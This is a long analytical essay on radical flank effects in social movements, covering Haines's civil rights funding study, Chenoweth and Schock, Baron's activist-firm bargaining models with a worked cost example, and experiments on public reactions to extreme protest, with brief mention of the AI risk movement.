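# Radical Flank Effects in Movements Against Nuclear Power, GM Crops and Geoengineering, and What They Suggest for AI

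## What the radical flank effect is and how it was first studied

The radical flank effect is the effect, good or bad, that the radical groups in a social movement have on its moderate groups. The moderates typically lobby, give expert testimony, go to court, march with a permit and negotiate. The radical flank consists of the groups whose tactics or demands outsiders find much less acceptable. The effect is positive when the moderates win more support, money, access or concessions because the radical flank exists, and negative when they lose any of these because of it. A concession is something an opponent gives up under pressure, such as a cancelled power plant, a withdrawn product or a new rule.

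The idea came out of research on American movements of the 1960s and 1970s. In 1975 the political scientist Jo Freeman wrote about the radical flank of the women's liberation movement. *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) summarises Freeman's argument that lesbian and socialist feminist groups gave mainstream groups such as the National Organization for Women more bargaining power by demanding more than the mainstream would. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in 1984 and was the first to study the effect systematically, using the funding of civil rights organisations.

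The same question applies to movements that try to stop or restrain a technology. From the 1970s on, some opponents of nuclear power fought reactors in licensing hearings and courtrooms, while others occupied building sites and a few turned to sabotage. Some opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops, plants whose genes scientists have altered in a laboratory, lobbied for labels and bans, and others pulled up plants in test fields. Geoengineering is the deliberate alteration of the climate, for instance by spreading particles that reflect sunlight. Its opponents have relied mostly on letters, petitions and local objections to small outdoor experiments, so they have hardly any radical flank. The AI risk movement, whose members fear that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, is the youngest of the four. Much of its work is research and policy, some of it done inside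 the companies that build AI. Other members protest in public for a halt to AI development, and a few have blocked the doors of company offices.

### Radical in what way, and to whom

Chenoweth and Schock reviewed the literature and found that scholars judge how radical a group is by three criteria. The first is its methods, where scholars rank sit-ins and blockades as more radical than lobbying, and violence as more radical than blockades. The second is how much change the group wants, from modest reform to revolution. The third is its attitude, which includes violent language, an exclusionary ideology and a refusal to compromise.

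A group can have radical demands but moderate tactics, or the reverse. It may petition for the closure of every reactor in the country, or chain its members to the gate until it gets one more safety inspection. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, varied demands and tactics separately in two experiments and found that tactics accounted for most of the effect on support for moderates. Chenoweth and Schock avoided the ambiguity by studying only armed groups. One study of "radical flanks" may therefore concern guerrillas and another people sitting in a road, and a finding about guerrillas may not apply to the people in the road.

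Whether a group counts as radical also depends on the audience. *Radical Flank Effects*, a later summary by Haines, ties the label to how much legitimacy "relevant external audiences" grant to a group's aims, rhetoric and tactics. By the 1960s most white liberals regarded the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), with its lawyers and lobbyists, as safely moderate, though it had once been considered radical. The Ford Foundation began to give openly to such groups in 1966. White supremacists did not see these groups as moderate, and they responded to the grants with hate mail and calls to boycott Ford cars, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center.

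Martin Luther King's organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), could also seem radical or moderate depending on the comparison. Haines ranked it toward the radical end of the movement, but King looked like the reasonable choice next to Malcolm X, the Black nationalist. Malcolm X intended this contrast. On a visit to Selma, Alabama, in 1965, he explained that if white people saw the alternative, "perhaps they'll be more willing to hear Dr. King."

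A radical flank effect can occur only if outsiders notice that the movement has two factions. Rooney (2024), in *Harmony in Discord*, a thesis on the civil rights case, takes this condition from the political scientist Devashree Gupta. On this view, if outsiders think all the groups share an outlook and tactics, they treat them as one movement, and its reputation, good or bad, applies to every group.

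### Three parties and three outcomes

Haines defines the effect as a process involving radicals, moderates and third parties outside the movement. For activists, the most important third party is usually the target, meaning the company, regulator or government they want to change. But Haines's term also covers donors, voters, journalists and neighbours, who may react differently from the target. For example, an electricity company may cancel a reactor to end a blockade that has turned the whole district against the protesters.

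So it matters which outcome a study measures. One is the standing of the moderates, including whether people trust and join them, donors fund them and ministers take their calls. Another is support for the cause, such as the share of the public that wants fewer reactors or a ban on a crop. A third is what happened to the technology, such as whether companies built the plant, sold the seed or ran the experiment.

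Support for moderate groups can rise without support for their policies rising, so a study that measures only the first can make a protest look more successful than it was. For Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, pollsters questioned the same 1,415 people in Britain before and after a week in November 2022 when the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to grow warmer towards Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Their support for climate policies did not rise with their awareness, and the relationship was slightly negative but not statistically significant.

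The fate of the technology can also diverge from the other two. A moderate group may win a seat on an advisory committee while reactors are still built on schedule, and a technology may fail because it is too expensive while the public still dislikes everyone who campaigned against it.

### Haines and the money

Haines tested a common belief of the time, that Black militants had turned white Americans against the whole civil rights movement and so undone the moderates' gains. Haines first published the work as a 1984 article on funding between 1957 and 1970, and then as a book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*. In the book, Haines argued the reverse, that growing radicalism had helped the mainstream organisations.

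Haines's test used what he called exogenous income, meaning gifts and grants from outside the organisations, whether from individuals, churches, labour unions, foundations, corporations, social clubs or the government. If outside income to the moderates rose as radicals became more prominent, Haines counted a positive effect, and if it fell, a negative one. One advantage of this measure is that donating costs money, while agreeing with a pollster does not. Another is that a historian can use account books to follow the same groups year by year through a period when nobody was running suitable surveys.

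In *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of the book, the political scientist Mary Nell Morgan (1990) reports that Haines placed seven organisations on a line from moderate to radical. The National Urban League, which worked on jobs, training and housing, stood at the moderate end, followed by the NAACP, the Legal Defense and Educational Fund (its former legal arm) and the Southern Regional Council. King's SCLC came next, then the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), and last the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). Haines collected figures on their outside income from 1952 to 1970.

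The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957 on, and the movement's total outside income grew dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965, when SNCC and CORE were turning from integration towards Black Power, the income of both generally fell. The moderates' income did not fall with it, as it should have if there had been a backlash against the whole movement. Haines concluded that donors had become aware of the radical alternative and chosen to fund the groups they found acceptable, including some they had earlier thought too radical.

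Haines used legislation as a second measure. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act and the Economic Opportunity Act in 1964, and the Voting Rights Act and the Elementary and Secondary Education Act in 1965, during a racial crisis. Together, these laws met longstanding demands of the NAACP and the Urban League, such as integrated schools and protection for Black voters. In Haines's interpretation, officials who had to choose between moderate and radical demands chose the moderate ones.

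The evidence is weaker than Haines's conclusion suggests. Morgan reports that 46 percent of the outside-income figures are either estimates or missing, which Haines acknowledged. Haines credits the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers with making the moderates look acceptable, yet neither is among the seven organisations he studied, perhaps because no reliable accounts exist. The timing is also a problem. The moderates' income began to rise in 1957, three years before students founded SNCC and nine before "Black Power" became a slogan. The Panthers formed in October 1966, after Congress had passed all four laws, so they could not have helped pass them. Sit-ins, mass marches, the early urban riots and Malcolm X's speeches could have, but King's SCLC and others whom later readers would hardly call a radical flank did much of that.

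Records from one large donor, the Ford Foundation, only partly support Haines. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Ford's domestic grant money that went to work relating to African Americans rose from 2.5 to 40 percent. The Urban League received by far the most of any civil rights group, and the NAACP's legal fund received grants of $1 million and $1.15 million. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's history, uneasy staff tried to strengthen the moderates as a counterweight to the extremes as riots peaked in 1967, which is close to the motive Haines inferred from funding totals.

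But Ford had other reasons. McGeorge Bundy, who came from the White House to become its president in 1966, made racial equality a priority, and some of the staff had already been pressing for such grants. Ford also preferred moderates before the riots. In 1965 Christopher Edley, its first African American programme officer, visited SCLC, CORE and SNCC and judged that none could give the movement steady leadership. Foundations in any field like to fund established organisations. The radicals may have led Ford to give more money, and sooner, but its records do not show how much difference they made.

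Funders may also influence what groups do with their money, so more funding for the moderates can mean a narrower cause. In 1967 Ford gave $475,000 to the Cleveland chapter of CORE, a group at the radical end of Haines's spectrum, and Ford's staff wrote of steering the militants towards "constructive action." Similarly, the NAACP moved its main effort from lynching to education between the 1920s and the 1940s, a shift that Megan Ming Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, attributes to its biggest funder, the Garland Fund.

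Chenoweth and Schock make a related objection to Haines, arguing that funding is a means and that a movement can raise money successfully but do badly in the long run. They cite Omar Wasow's research on thousands of American counties in the 1960s and 1970s, which found that counties near violent protests voted more Republican, while those near nonviolent protests voted more Democratic. If Haines and Wasow are both right, the moderates' funding and their allies' electoral prospects moved in opposite directions. Haines's finding is therefore much weaker evidence about support for the cause than about the moderates' standing.

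### Two things that are easy to mistake for it

To show a radical flank effect, a study has to show that the presence of a more radical group changed something for the moderates, perhaps by making them look sensible by comparison or by making the target prefer to bargain with them. A blockade can put an issue on the front page and frighten a minister into acting even if the movement has no moderates. Evidence that disruptive protest shifted opinion on nuclear power, for example, is therefore not enough to show a flank effect.

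Anger at the radicals is also different from a negative flank effect, which occurs only if that anger spreads to the moderates. Most people dislike groups that destroy property or threaten violence, as experiments have repeatedly confirmed. But a poll that finds a protest group unpopular doesn't show whether the moderates lost support too. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, participants thought worse of a group that used radical tactics and better of the moderate group they read about afterwards. Income figures likewise show that donors deserted the militant CORE and SNCC but went on giving to the Urban League.

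### What would have happened anyway

Every claim that a radical flank did or did not change the fate of a technology faces the counterfactual problem, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the radicals. Suppose that rioters storm the building site of a nuclear plant in spring, and the electricity company cancels the plant in autumn. Electricity demand has also fallen that year, so the company no longer has customers for the plant's output. The riot might have caused the cancellation, as activists will say. It might also have made no difference, or even delayed the cancellation by some months because the directors did not want to be seen giving in to violence. The historical record would look the same in each case.

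Other events can also confound studies of small, recent protests. Just Stop Oil's week on the motorway overlapped with the COP27 climate conference, and support for climate policies rose between the two surveys. Social Change Lab attributed the rise largely to news coverage of the conference. It argued that the protest also had its own effect, because awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies in general. That is a fair argument, but people who follow the news closely will have heard more about both the protest and the conference.

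Cause and effect can also run the other way. Simpson and colleagues point out that a group may turn to radical tactics because the moderates are winning and getting all the attention, and that a moderate group may soften its demands to distance itself from an unpopular radical one. In both cases, radicals and successful moderates appear together even though the radicals did not cause the success. Haines's income graphs could partly reflect this, since SNCC became more militant in years when the moderates were already doing well.

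A radical flank may affect a movement even when no change is visible. Chenoweth and Schock give the example of an armed group that protects demonstrators from the police but also scares off many who would have joined them. The two effects may cancel out, leaving researchers nothing to measure. Chenoweth and Schock also warn against generalising from any single movement, which most of the early work on the radical flank did, usually with an American case.

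## How a radical flank could help or hurt in theory

Chenoweth and Schock drew on earlier research to list four ways an armed group could help a peaceful campaign and four ways it could hurt one. They then looked for clear evidence of each in four campaigns against authoritarian rule: the Philippines from 1983 to 1986, Burma in 1988, and South Africa from 1952 to 1961 and from 1983 to 1994. They found both help and harm in the Philippines and in the later South African campaign. Most of these mechanisms could also operate when the radicals are unarmed and only block a road.

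### Contrast and taint

Suppose a group asks the government to stop licensing new reactors for five years. While the group is the loudest critic of nuclear power, a minister may consider this demand extreme. Then other activists occupy a building site and call for every reactor in the country to be closed. The first group's proposal has not changed, but it now falls in the middle of the demands the minister hears, so backing it looks like a compromise. This is the contrast mechanism. Haines believed it had worked on donors, and it could also work on journalists and voters.

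Radicals can also make moderates look worse. People who know little about a movement may hear of the occupation and conclude that everyone who opposes reactors behaves like that. *The Radical Flank Revisited* (Grandy and Hiatt, 2023) cites a study of British animal rights campaigning in which the media gave moderates and radicals the same bad reputation, and the whole movement became much less effective.

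In the Philippines, Communist guerrillas were fighting the dictator Ferdinand Marcos when the murder of an opposition politician set off a separate, unarmed mass movement. Chenoweth and Schock judge that the guerrillas, who threatened the interests of the elite and the middle class, probably made the unarmed movement much more acceptable to both groups and to the American government. The guerrillas' violence did not discredit the unarmed movement, most likely because the two were so clearly separate. The Catholic Church, for instance, backed the unarmed movement and kept criticising the guerrillas.

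Moderates can distance themselves from radicals. McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015), in *Are You One of Those Women?*, studied Texan women's groups that sought an Equal Legal Rights Amendment between the late 1950s and the early 1970s. They found that open conflict within the movement helped moderates win a hearing from politicians, because it let them show publicly that they were different from the radicals.

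A researcher can tell contrast from taint by describing a radical group to some participants, chosen at random, and then asking all of them to rate a moderate group. Those who heard about the radicals will rate the moderates higher under contrast and lower under taint. If the ratings don't differ, neither mechanism is at work. In a historical case, the nearest equivalent is a letter or minute in which a donor or official cites the radicals as a reason for backing or dropping the moderates.

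### Attention

A radical flank may also raise an issue's salience, meaning how much attention the public and politicians pay to it. When a blockade gets on the news, more people think about reactors and politicians need a response, so moderates with a proposal ready can benefit even if they look no better than before. Grandy and Hiatt cite research on Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which concluded that its anarchists made it easier for more moderate socialists to put income inequality on the political agenda.

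But the attention may go to the wrong subject. According to Chenoweth and Schock, Wasow also found that Americans tended to name civil rights as the country's most important problem when nonviolent protest was more frequent, and "law and order" when violent protest was more frequent. So a count of headlines is poor evidence that the attention helps the movement. If the stories are about trespass and traffic, or if reporters write them without contacting the moderates, the moderates have probably gained nothing.

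In a stronger version of this idea, the radicals create a political crisis and the government resolves it in the moderates' favour. Chenoweth and Schock found no clear evidence of this in any of their four cases. They attribute the Philippine crisis mainly to Marcos's corruption and incompetence and the defiance of millions of unarmed people, and the South African crisis mainly to labour strikes and ungovernable townships.

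### Repression, lost members and quarrels

Repression was the only mechanism that Chenoweth and Schock found in all four cases. The government uses the radicals' violence to justify arrests and new restrictions, which the police then use against peaceful protesters too. In June 1952 the African National Congress (ANC) and its allies began a campaign of peaceful disobedience against the apartheid laws. The organisers condemned the riots that broke out in October, but the government used them to justify new controls on meetings and individuals, and it raised the penalties for civil disobedience. The organisers called off the campaign the following April. In Burma, the armed rebels were in distant border regions and independent of the protesters in the cities, yet the government justified its attacks on the protesters by describing both groups as the same kind of threat.

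Governments also repress movements that have no radical flank, so repression alone is weak evidence that radicals caused it. The South African police had arrested more than 5,000 people by October 1952, while the campaign was still completely nonviolent. In a democracy, a law that follows soon after an act of sabotage, cites it as the reason and restricts lawful groups too would be good evidence that radicals had brought repression on the wider movement. A law that ministers had drafted earlier, or that prosecutors use only against saboteurs, would be evidence against this. *Waves of Contention*, which compares the American civil rights, animal rights and AIDS movements, also reports that a lack of formal organisation among radicals appears to incite state repression.

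A radical flank can reduce turnout, because some people who would join a march with a permit will stay at home if they expect a fight with the police, and others do not want their names linked to sabotage. A smaller campaign weakens the moderates' claim to speak for a large public. The campaigns with armed flanks that Chenoweth and Schock studied were on average about half as large as the others, though they note that low turnout may itself lead some activists to take up arms. Radicals can also draw people in. In South Africa in the 1980s, the culture of resistance around the ANC's armed wing helped to mobilise unarmed protest, at a time when the armed wing mostly attacked buildings and equipment and spared white civilians. Comparing turnout before and after the radicals' first action would help to show which effect is larger in a given movement.

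Radicals and moderates also argue with each other, and compete for the same donors, volunteers and reporters. *Infighting and Insurrection* (Ghaziani and Kretschmer, 2019) reviews the research on such conflict. Doug McAdam concluded that disputes between factions drained civil rights organisations of "unity, energy, and resolve". William Gamson studied 53 American protest groups and found that those that split failed more often. But he measured conflict only by formal splits, so his study cannot show what happens to groups that argue and stay together. Groups that are already failing may also be more likely to split.

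Later work found that internal disputes can also benefit a movement. In Robert Benford's study of the nuclear disarmament movement, disputes over how to present the cause exhausted some organisations but energised others, and helped the movement make its case in several different ways. A split can also give cautious supporters somewhere to go. In the early days of the National Organization for Women, conservative members from Ohio walked out over its support for abortion rights, and later formed a group that women uneasy about the issue could join. So if a movement's lobbying, membership and joint events hold up, its internal disputes are probably doing it little harm.

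### Settling with the moderates

The bargaining mechanism depends on the target's calculations and doesn't require a change in public opinion. Radicals threaten a company or regulator with losses, so the target wants a settlement. But radicals are hard to make a deal with because, as Grandy and Hiatt point out, their tactics are disruptive and they typically demand more than a regulator can give. The target therefore turns to the moderates, grants part of what they ask, and hopes that the deal will satisfy the radicals or isolate them.

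Grandy and Hiatt argue that this is most likely when the law leaves a regulator wide discretion, because the public then holds the agency responsible for its decisions, whereas an agency applying a detailed statute can blame the legislature. Their data on American hydroelectric licences fit this argument.

If a target is bargaining in this way, we would expect it to open talks with the moderates soon after the radicals escalate, offer the moderates more than before, and mention the radicals in its internal papers. The explanation fails if similar targets make similar deals where there are no radicals, or if the target breaks off talks after each attack.

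The case of Staples, the American office supplies chain, shows how hard real examples can be to interpret. The Rainforest Action Network, a confrontational group, protested against Staples' purchases from companies that were destroying Indonesian forests. In Grandy and Hiatt's account, Staples responded by cooperating with the moderate Environmental Defense Fund. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) describes what may be a later episode. Staples had stopped buying from an Indonesian supplier, resumed after the supplier pledged to preserve forests, and agreed to work with Greenpeace to monitor the pledge. The Rainforest Action Network kept protesting at Staples' stores even though the company now had a moderate partner. Greenpeace was moderate only by comparison, since Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Shades of Green* classes it with the groups that confront corporations.

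### Models of activists and firms

Economists call campaigns aimed directly at companies "private politics". Thomas Lyon of the University of Michigan describes two kinds of campaigner in *The Environmental Movement Good Cops and Bad Cops*, an article for the magazine Resources. "Bad cops" threaten a company with boycotts or bad publicity, while "good cops" offer it expertise and an endorsement. The Rainforest Action Network acted as a bad cop when it campaigned for two years against Home Depot, which in 1999 promised to phase out wood from endangered forests. The Environmental Defense Fund acted as a good cop when it worked with McDonald's to get rid of its styrofoam boxes. Each example involves only one kind of group, but the formal models cover companies that face both.

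*Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier 2007) presents an early model of a single organisation that can both threaten a firm and reward it. *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron 2012) divides these roles between a confrontational activist and a cooperative one. The greater the threat from the confrontational activist, the harder firms compete to work with the cooperative one. The moderate thus gains from the other activist's threat, which economists call a positive externality.

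In Baron's model, when firms would rather fight than give in, the cooperative activist chooses to work with the socially responsible firm, and the confrontational one attacks the firm that cares only about profit. So if a historian finds that the moderates' corporate partners behave better than the radicals' targets, the firms may have differed before the activists approached them.

Baron and colleagues extended this model and added numbers. Two firms, Adcom and Tracker, sell technology that identifies internet users for advertisers. PrivacyPlus, the moderate, wants strong privacy rules and can work with only one firm, which then gets an endorsement worth $20. Stryker, the radical, attacks the other firm, causing it $30 of harm. Each firm offers PrivacyPlus a privacy policy, measured by the advertising revenue the firm would lose, and PrivacyPlus chooses between the two offers.

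The chosen firm gains 20, minus whatever it offered, and the other firm loses 30. Being chosen is therefore worth any offer up to 50, and because each firm can outbid the other, both offers rise to 50. If Stryker can do harm of 45, the offers rise to 65. Without Stryker, they would stop at 20, the value of the endorsement. Each firm's offer is therefore *r + h*, where *r* is the reward for cooperating and *h* is the harm the firm avoids. PrivacyPlus threatens nobody, but it gains a dollar for every extra dollar of harm the radicals threaten.

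The result changes somewhat if the moderate may prefer one firm and the firms do not know how strongly. Both then offer less than 50. The firm that seems to be favoured can offer less than its rival, and the moderate will still usually choose it if the two face equal threats.

A moderate who understands the game would therefore help fund the radicals' campaign. Stryker has only $10 to spend, which produces the harm of 30. If PrivacyPlus contributes another $10, the harm rises to 45 and the offers rise by 15, which more than covers the contribution. A second $10 adds only 7 more, so PrivacyPlus would lose by giving it unless it also counts the 7 that Stryker wins from its own target.

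Baron and colleagues paid people small amounts to play these roles on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks, and obtained 837 usable responses. The firms' offers rose with the threat but were $8 to $14 below the predicted levels. Of the 161 people who played PrivacyPlus, 32 percent gave Stryker nothing, half gave $10 and 17 percent gave $20. When PrivacyPlus players chose a partner, 69 percent picked Adcom, which already had a basic privacy policy. How extreme they thought Stryker was had no significant effect on either decision, which is some evidence that bargaining can work without contrast.

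The experiment cannot show that real firms behave like this. According to the paper, it was meant to measure behaviour within the model, not to test the theory. The players could see the amount of harm in dollars, and the instructions for PrivacyPlus stated that Stryker would halt its campaign once its target adopted a strong enough policy. Real companies have to guess both the harm and whether the campaign will stop.

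### A worked example

A simple example shows how much depends on that second guess. A group of moderates makes a demand that would cost a firm $40 million. If the firm refuses, there is a 30 percent chance that the moderates win in court or persuade a regulator to act, which would cost the firm $50 million. The average cost of refusing is therefore $15 million, which is less than the cost of agreeing, so the firm refuses.

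Now a radical flank appears, and its blockades will cost the firm another 30 on average if it refuses, which raises the cost of refusing to 45. If a concession to the moderates would end the blockades, conceding costs 40 and the firm concedes. If a concession would only halve the blockades, the firm would pay 40 for it and still lose 15 to the blockades, for a total of 55, so it refuses.

Taint has a similar effect. If the blockades discredit the moderates with judges and regulators and cut the moderates' chance of winning from 30 to 10 percent, their threat is worth only 5. Refusing then costs the firm 35, so it refuses, even though a concession would have ended the blockades.

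| Situation | Cost of conceding | Cost of refusing | The firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates only | 40 | 15 | refuses |
| Radical flank, and a concession ends its campaign | 40 | 45 | concedes |
| Radical flank, and a concession halves its campaign | 55 | 45 | refuses |
| Radical flank discredits the moderates, and a concession ends its campaign | 40 | 35 | refuses |

In general, the firm concedes if the cost of the concession is less than *m + sR*, where *m* is the average cost of the moderates' threat, *R* is the average cost of the radicals' campaign, and *s* is the share of that campaign that a concession would stop. With the numbers above, *s* must be more than five sixths. If *s* is zero, the radicals' campaign doesn't affect the firm's decision, whether it costs the firm 30 or 300, because the firm will suffer it either way. A more damaging campaign can make up for a lower *s*, but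 if a concession stops only half of the campaign, the campaign must cost more than 50 before the firm concedes. Doing more damage therefore may not win a concession, and it may also reduce *m*.

The same point applies to Baron and colleagues' game, where the endorsement protects the chosen firm completely. If the endorsement prevented only half of the 30 in damage that a campaign would do to the firm, the most a firm should offer would fall from 50 to 35.

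A real firm has other options that weaken the bargaining mechanism further. It could spend 10 on guards and court orders that prevent two thirds of the blockades. Refusing would then cost 35 (15 for the moderates, 10 for security and 10 for the remaining blockades), which is less than the 40 it would cost to concede, so the firm refuses. The firm may also worry that conceding will attract new demands. Lyon's article reports that campaigners have learned to pick firms that signal a willingness to change. If a concession ended the blockades but brought further demands with an average cost of 10, conceding would cost 50 and the firm would again refuse.

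### Who can call off the radicals?

The bargaining mechanism therefore needs a concession that calms the radicals, which the moderates who sign the agreement usually cannot promise. Baron and Diermeier's single organisation can stop its own campaign when it gets what it wants. A moderate group that has spent years disowning the radicals cannot stop theirs, and the more convincingly it has distanced itself, the less a company should expect an agreement with it to end their campaign. The separation that protected the moderates in the Philippines and Texas would be a handicap in bargaining. But a group that could get the radicals to stop would have to explain to the public why it had not done so earlier.

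Baron and colleagues recognise that the milder confrontational groups may back off after a deal while more radical ones may not, which they call a hold-up problem. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) worked with McDonald's on animal welfare for nine years, during which the extremist Animal Rights Militia attacked two of the company's California outlets in 2004. PETA itself ended the truce in 2009 and began a campaign against McDonald's.

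Their suggestion that moderates fund the radicals has the same problem. Funding would give the moderates some influence, but it would also tie them to the radicals if it became public. PETA's opponents have alleged in congressional hearings that PETA gave such support to people linked to the Animal Liberation Front. Baron and colleagues note that donors can fund the radicals instead. For example, the Tides Foundation gave money to both the Rainforest Action Network and the Environmental Defense Fund in 2013. In principle, such a donor could also stop funding the radicals after a settlement, but this would have little effect on groups that rely on volunteers and small gifts.

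Radicals' own motives may keep a campaign going. Holburn, Maxwell and Bonardi (2024), in *Safe Bets, Long Shots, and Toss-Ups*, model activists who benefit from a firm's compliance but also gain publicity and a "warm glow" from the fight. Activists who gain a lot from the fight itself have less reason to stop when the firm complies.

The objection is serious, but it does not rule the mechanism out. The firm does not need a promise if it has its own reasons to expect the radicals to leave it alone, which could include expecting them to move on to another target. Lyon's article argues that campaigners have an incentive to leave a firm alone only if its improvements make it a less attractive target than others. A retailer with a dozen rivals might count on that, but a national regulator, or the only company building a particular kind of plant, could not.

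Another reason to concede could be fear that a refusal would strengthen the radicals. If moderates keep failing, some of their members may join the radicals. Chenoweth and Schock write that the ANC's leaders took up arms in the early 1960s partly because they thought more militant organisations would otherwise overtake them. Moderates can honestly point to this risk while disowning the radicals, since it is a forecast and doesn't commit them to any action. In the worked example, blockades might then cost the firm 60 if it refused but still only 15 if it conceded. Its total cost would be 75 for refusing and 55 for conceding, so it would concede even though the blockades continued.

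The content of the concession also affects whether radicals can continue their protest. If an electricity company cancels a reactor, protesters no longer have a building site to occupy, whatever they think of nuclear power in general. But if a food company agrees to label its genetically modified ingredients, activists who want those crops out of the fields can still take action there.

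## Experiments and surveys on public support

Psychologists have run randomised experiments that can show whether radicals make moderates look better by contrast or damage their reputation by association. Participants are randomly assigned to read about the radicals or not, so any difference in how the two groups rate the moderates must come from the description or from chance. Other researchers have surveyed the public before and after real blockades. Their respondents are reacting to groups they have heard of, but other news between the surveys may also affect their answers.

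Researchers often give the size of an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. If *d* is 0.5 and one person is picked at random from each group, the person from the group with the higher average will give the higher answer about 64 times in 100. If *d* is 0.14, this will happen about 54 times in 100, only slightly more than the 50 expected by chance.

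### The protesters and their cause

In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments on how the public reacts to extreme protest, meaning protest that people see as very disruptive, harmful to others, or both. They preregistered three of the six, recording their predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to the psychology website Psyciencia. The movements included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion, and the extreme actions included blocking highways and vandalising property.

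In all six experiments, participants gave less support to movements that used more extreme actions. In five of the six they also gave less support to the movement's central cause, and this depended little on their politics or their earlier views of the issue. Participants thought the extreme protests were immoral and felt less emotional connection to the protesters. The explanation that best fit their answers was that these reactions made them identify less with the protesters, meaning they felt less similar to them or less of a sense of belonging with them.

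Activists seem to expect extreme tactics to win over the public. *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, an earlier version of the paper, also studied self-described political activists and found that this belief made them willing to use such tactics. The "dilemma" in the later version's title is that the actions that get a movement noticed also tend to make it less popular.

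Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective Aren't The Same* reports that the researchers listed reasons why this finding might not hold outside an experiment. If the police beat protesters, for example, the public may side with the protesters whatever they did beforehand. Extreme protest may also reduce support at first but raise awareness over a longer period than an online questionnaire covers.

The largest test of the same idea on climate protest is a preregistered experiment in France, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*. A representative sample of 8,001 French citizens read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were placed in a control group. People who read about the extreme actions were less supportive of the group behind them, less willing to join the climate movement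 and less favourable to policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These losses were larger for more extreme actions.

Smaller experiments have not always found that radical tactics reduce support for the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two by Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with a politically representative sample of 511 people in the UK. Participants read about protesters who either held placards at a peaceful rally or blockaded a property and defaced it with spray paint. They thought the blockaders more immoral, identified with them less and supported them less. But the researchers found no evidence that the tactics reduced support for the wider climate movement or for climate action.

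*The vegan dilemma* reports similarly uneven results from two preregistered experiments on peaceful but disruptive vegan protests, such as blocking traffic. In the first, with 449 people from Australia and the UK, the disruptive protests led to more negative attitudes towards vegans, but only among women. In the second, with 934 Australian students, they had no such effect.

These results need not conflict with the French one. If the harm to the cause is small, a study of a few hundred people will often miss it, while a study of 8,001 will probably find it. The French experiment also included damage to infrastructure, which is more extreme than anything in the vegan experiments. The studies disagree much less about attitudes toward the protesters themselves. People who read about a group using extreme tactics nearly always like that group less.

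### A separate moderate group

These results are not evidence about a radical flank, because participants rated the group that had blocked the highway, or its cause. Simpson and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on *The activist's dilemma*, told participants about two groups in the same movement and asked about both. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents in the first experiment.

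The animal rights experiment had 1,116 participants and varied the description of the first group. In one version the group held marches and teach-ins. In another it blocked traffic, doused streets and meat trucks with blood and entrails, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. The group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to using animals for food and other products. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group, which held demonstrations with singing and speeches.

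The climate experiment, with 1,656 participants, had the same structure. The first group either marched, or damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. It wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year.

Support for the moderate animal rights group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale when the other group used extreme tactics and 5.01 when it did not. For the moderate climate group, the averages were 73.2 and 69.3 out of 100. Both effects were small (*d* of about 0.14). Participants in the climate experiment also said they would be somewhat more willing to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions. The effect did not differ between Republicans and Democrats.

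Radical demands did not have this effect, and made no significant difference to support for the moderate group in either experiment. They did hurt the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, demanding an end to all use of animals lowered support for the first group by 1.9 points, twice as much as its extreme tactics did. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public judges a group more by its actions than by its stated goals, since a group can word its goals to look good.

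The moderates also seemed to gain more when the first group combined extreme tactics with moderate demands. In the animal rights experiment, extreme tactics raised support for the moderate group by 0.42 points when the first group's demands were moderate and by 0.05 when they were radical. The climate experiment showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both could be due to chance.

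Two features of the design probably made a positive effect easier to find. Participants read about the moderate group straight after the radical one, when the contrast was fresh. Someone who hears about a riot in March and gets a moderate group's leaflet in June may remember only that the movement somehow involved a riot. Also, nobody tried to persuade participants that the two groups were really one, as a movement's opponents often do. Simpson and colleagues point out both problems and note that successfully linking the groups could reverse the effect.

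There were signs of taint even in these favourable conditions. People who read about extreme tactics thought others would approve of the moderate climate group more, and people who expected more approval tended to support the group more themselves. Once the researchers adjusted for this expected approval, the remaining effect of the extreme tactics on support for the moderates was negative. Contrast was stronger than taint in this experiment, but both may have been at work.

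Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, carried out two similar experiments before Simpson's results were published. They also tested whether radicals lose support when compared with moderates. Participants read an invented newspaper article about two protest groups. In one version both groups were peaceful, in another both were violent, and in the third the larger group was peaceful and the smaller one violent. Each group's description was the same whether the other group was peaceful or violent. Support meant willingness to join a group's protests, give it money or share its posts.

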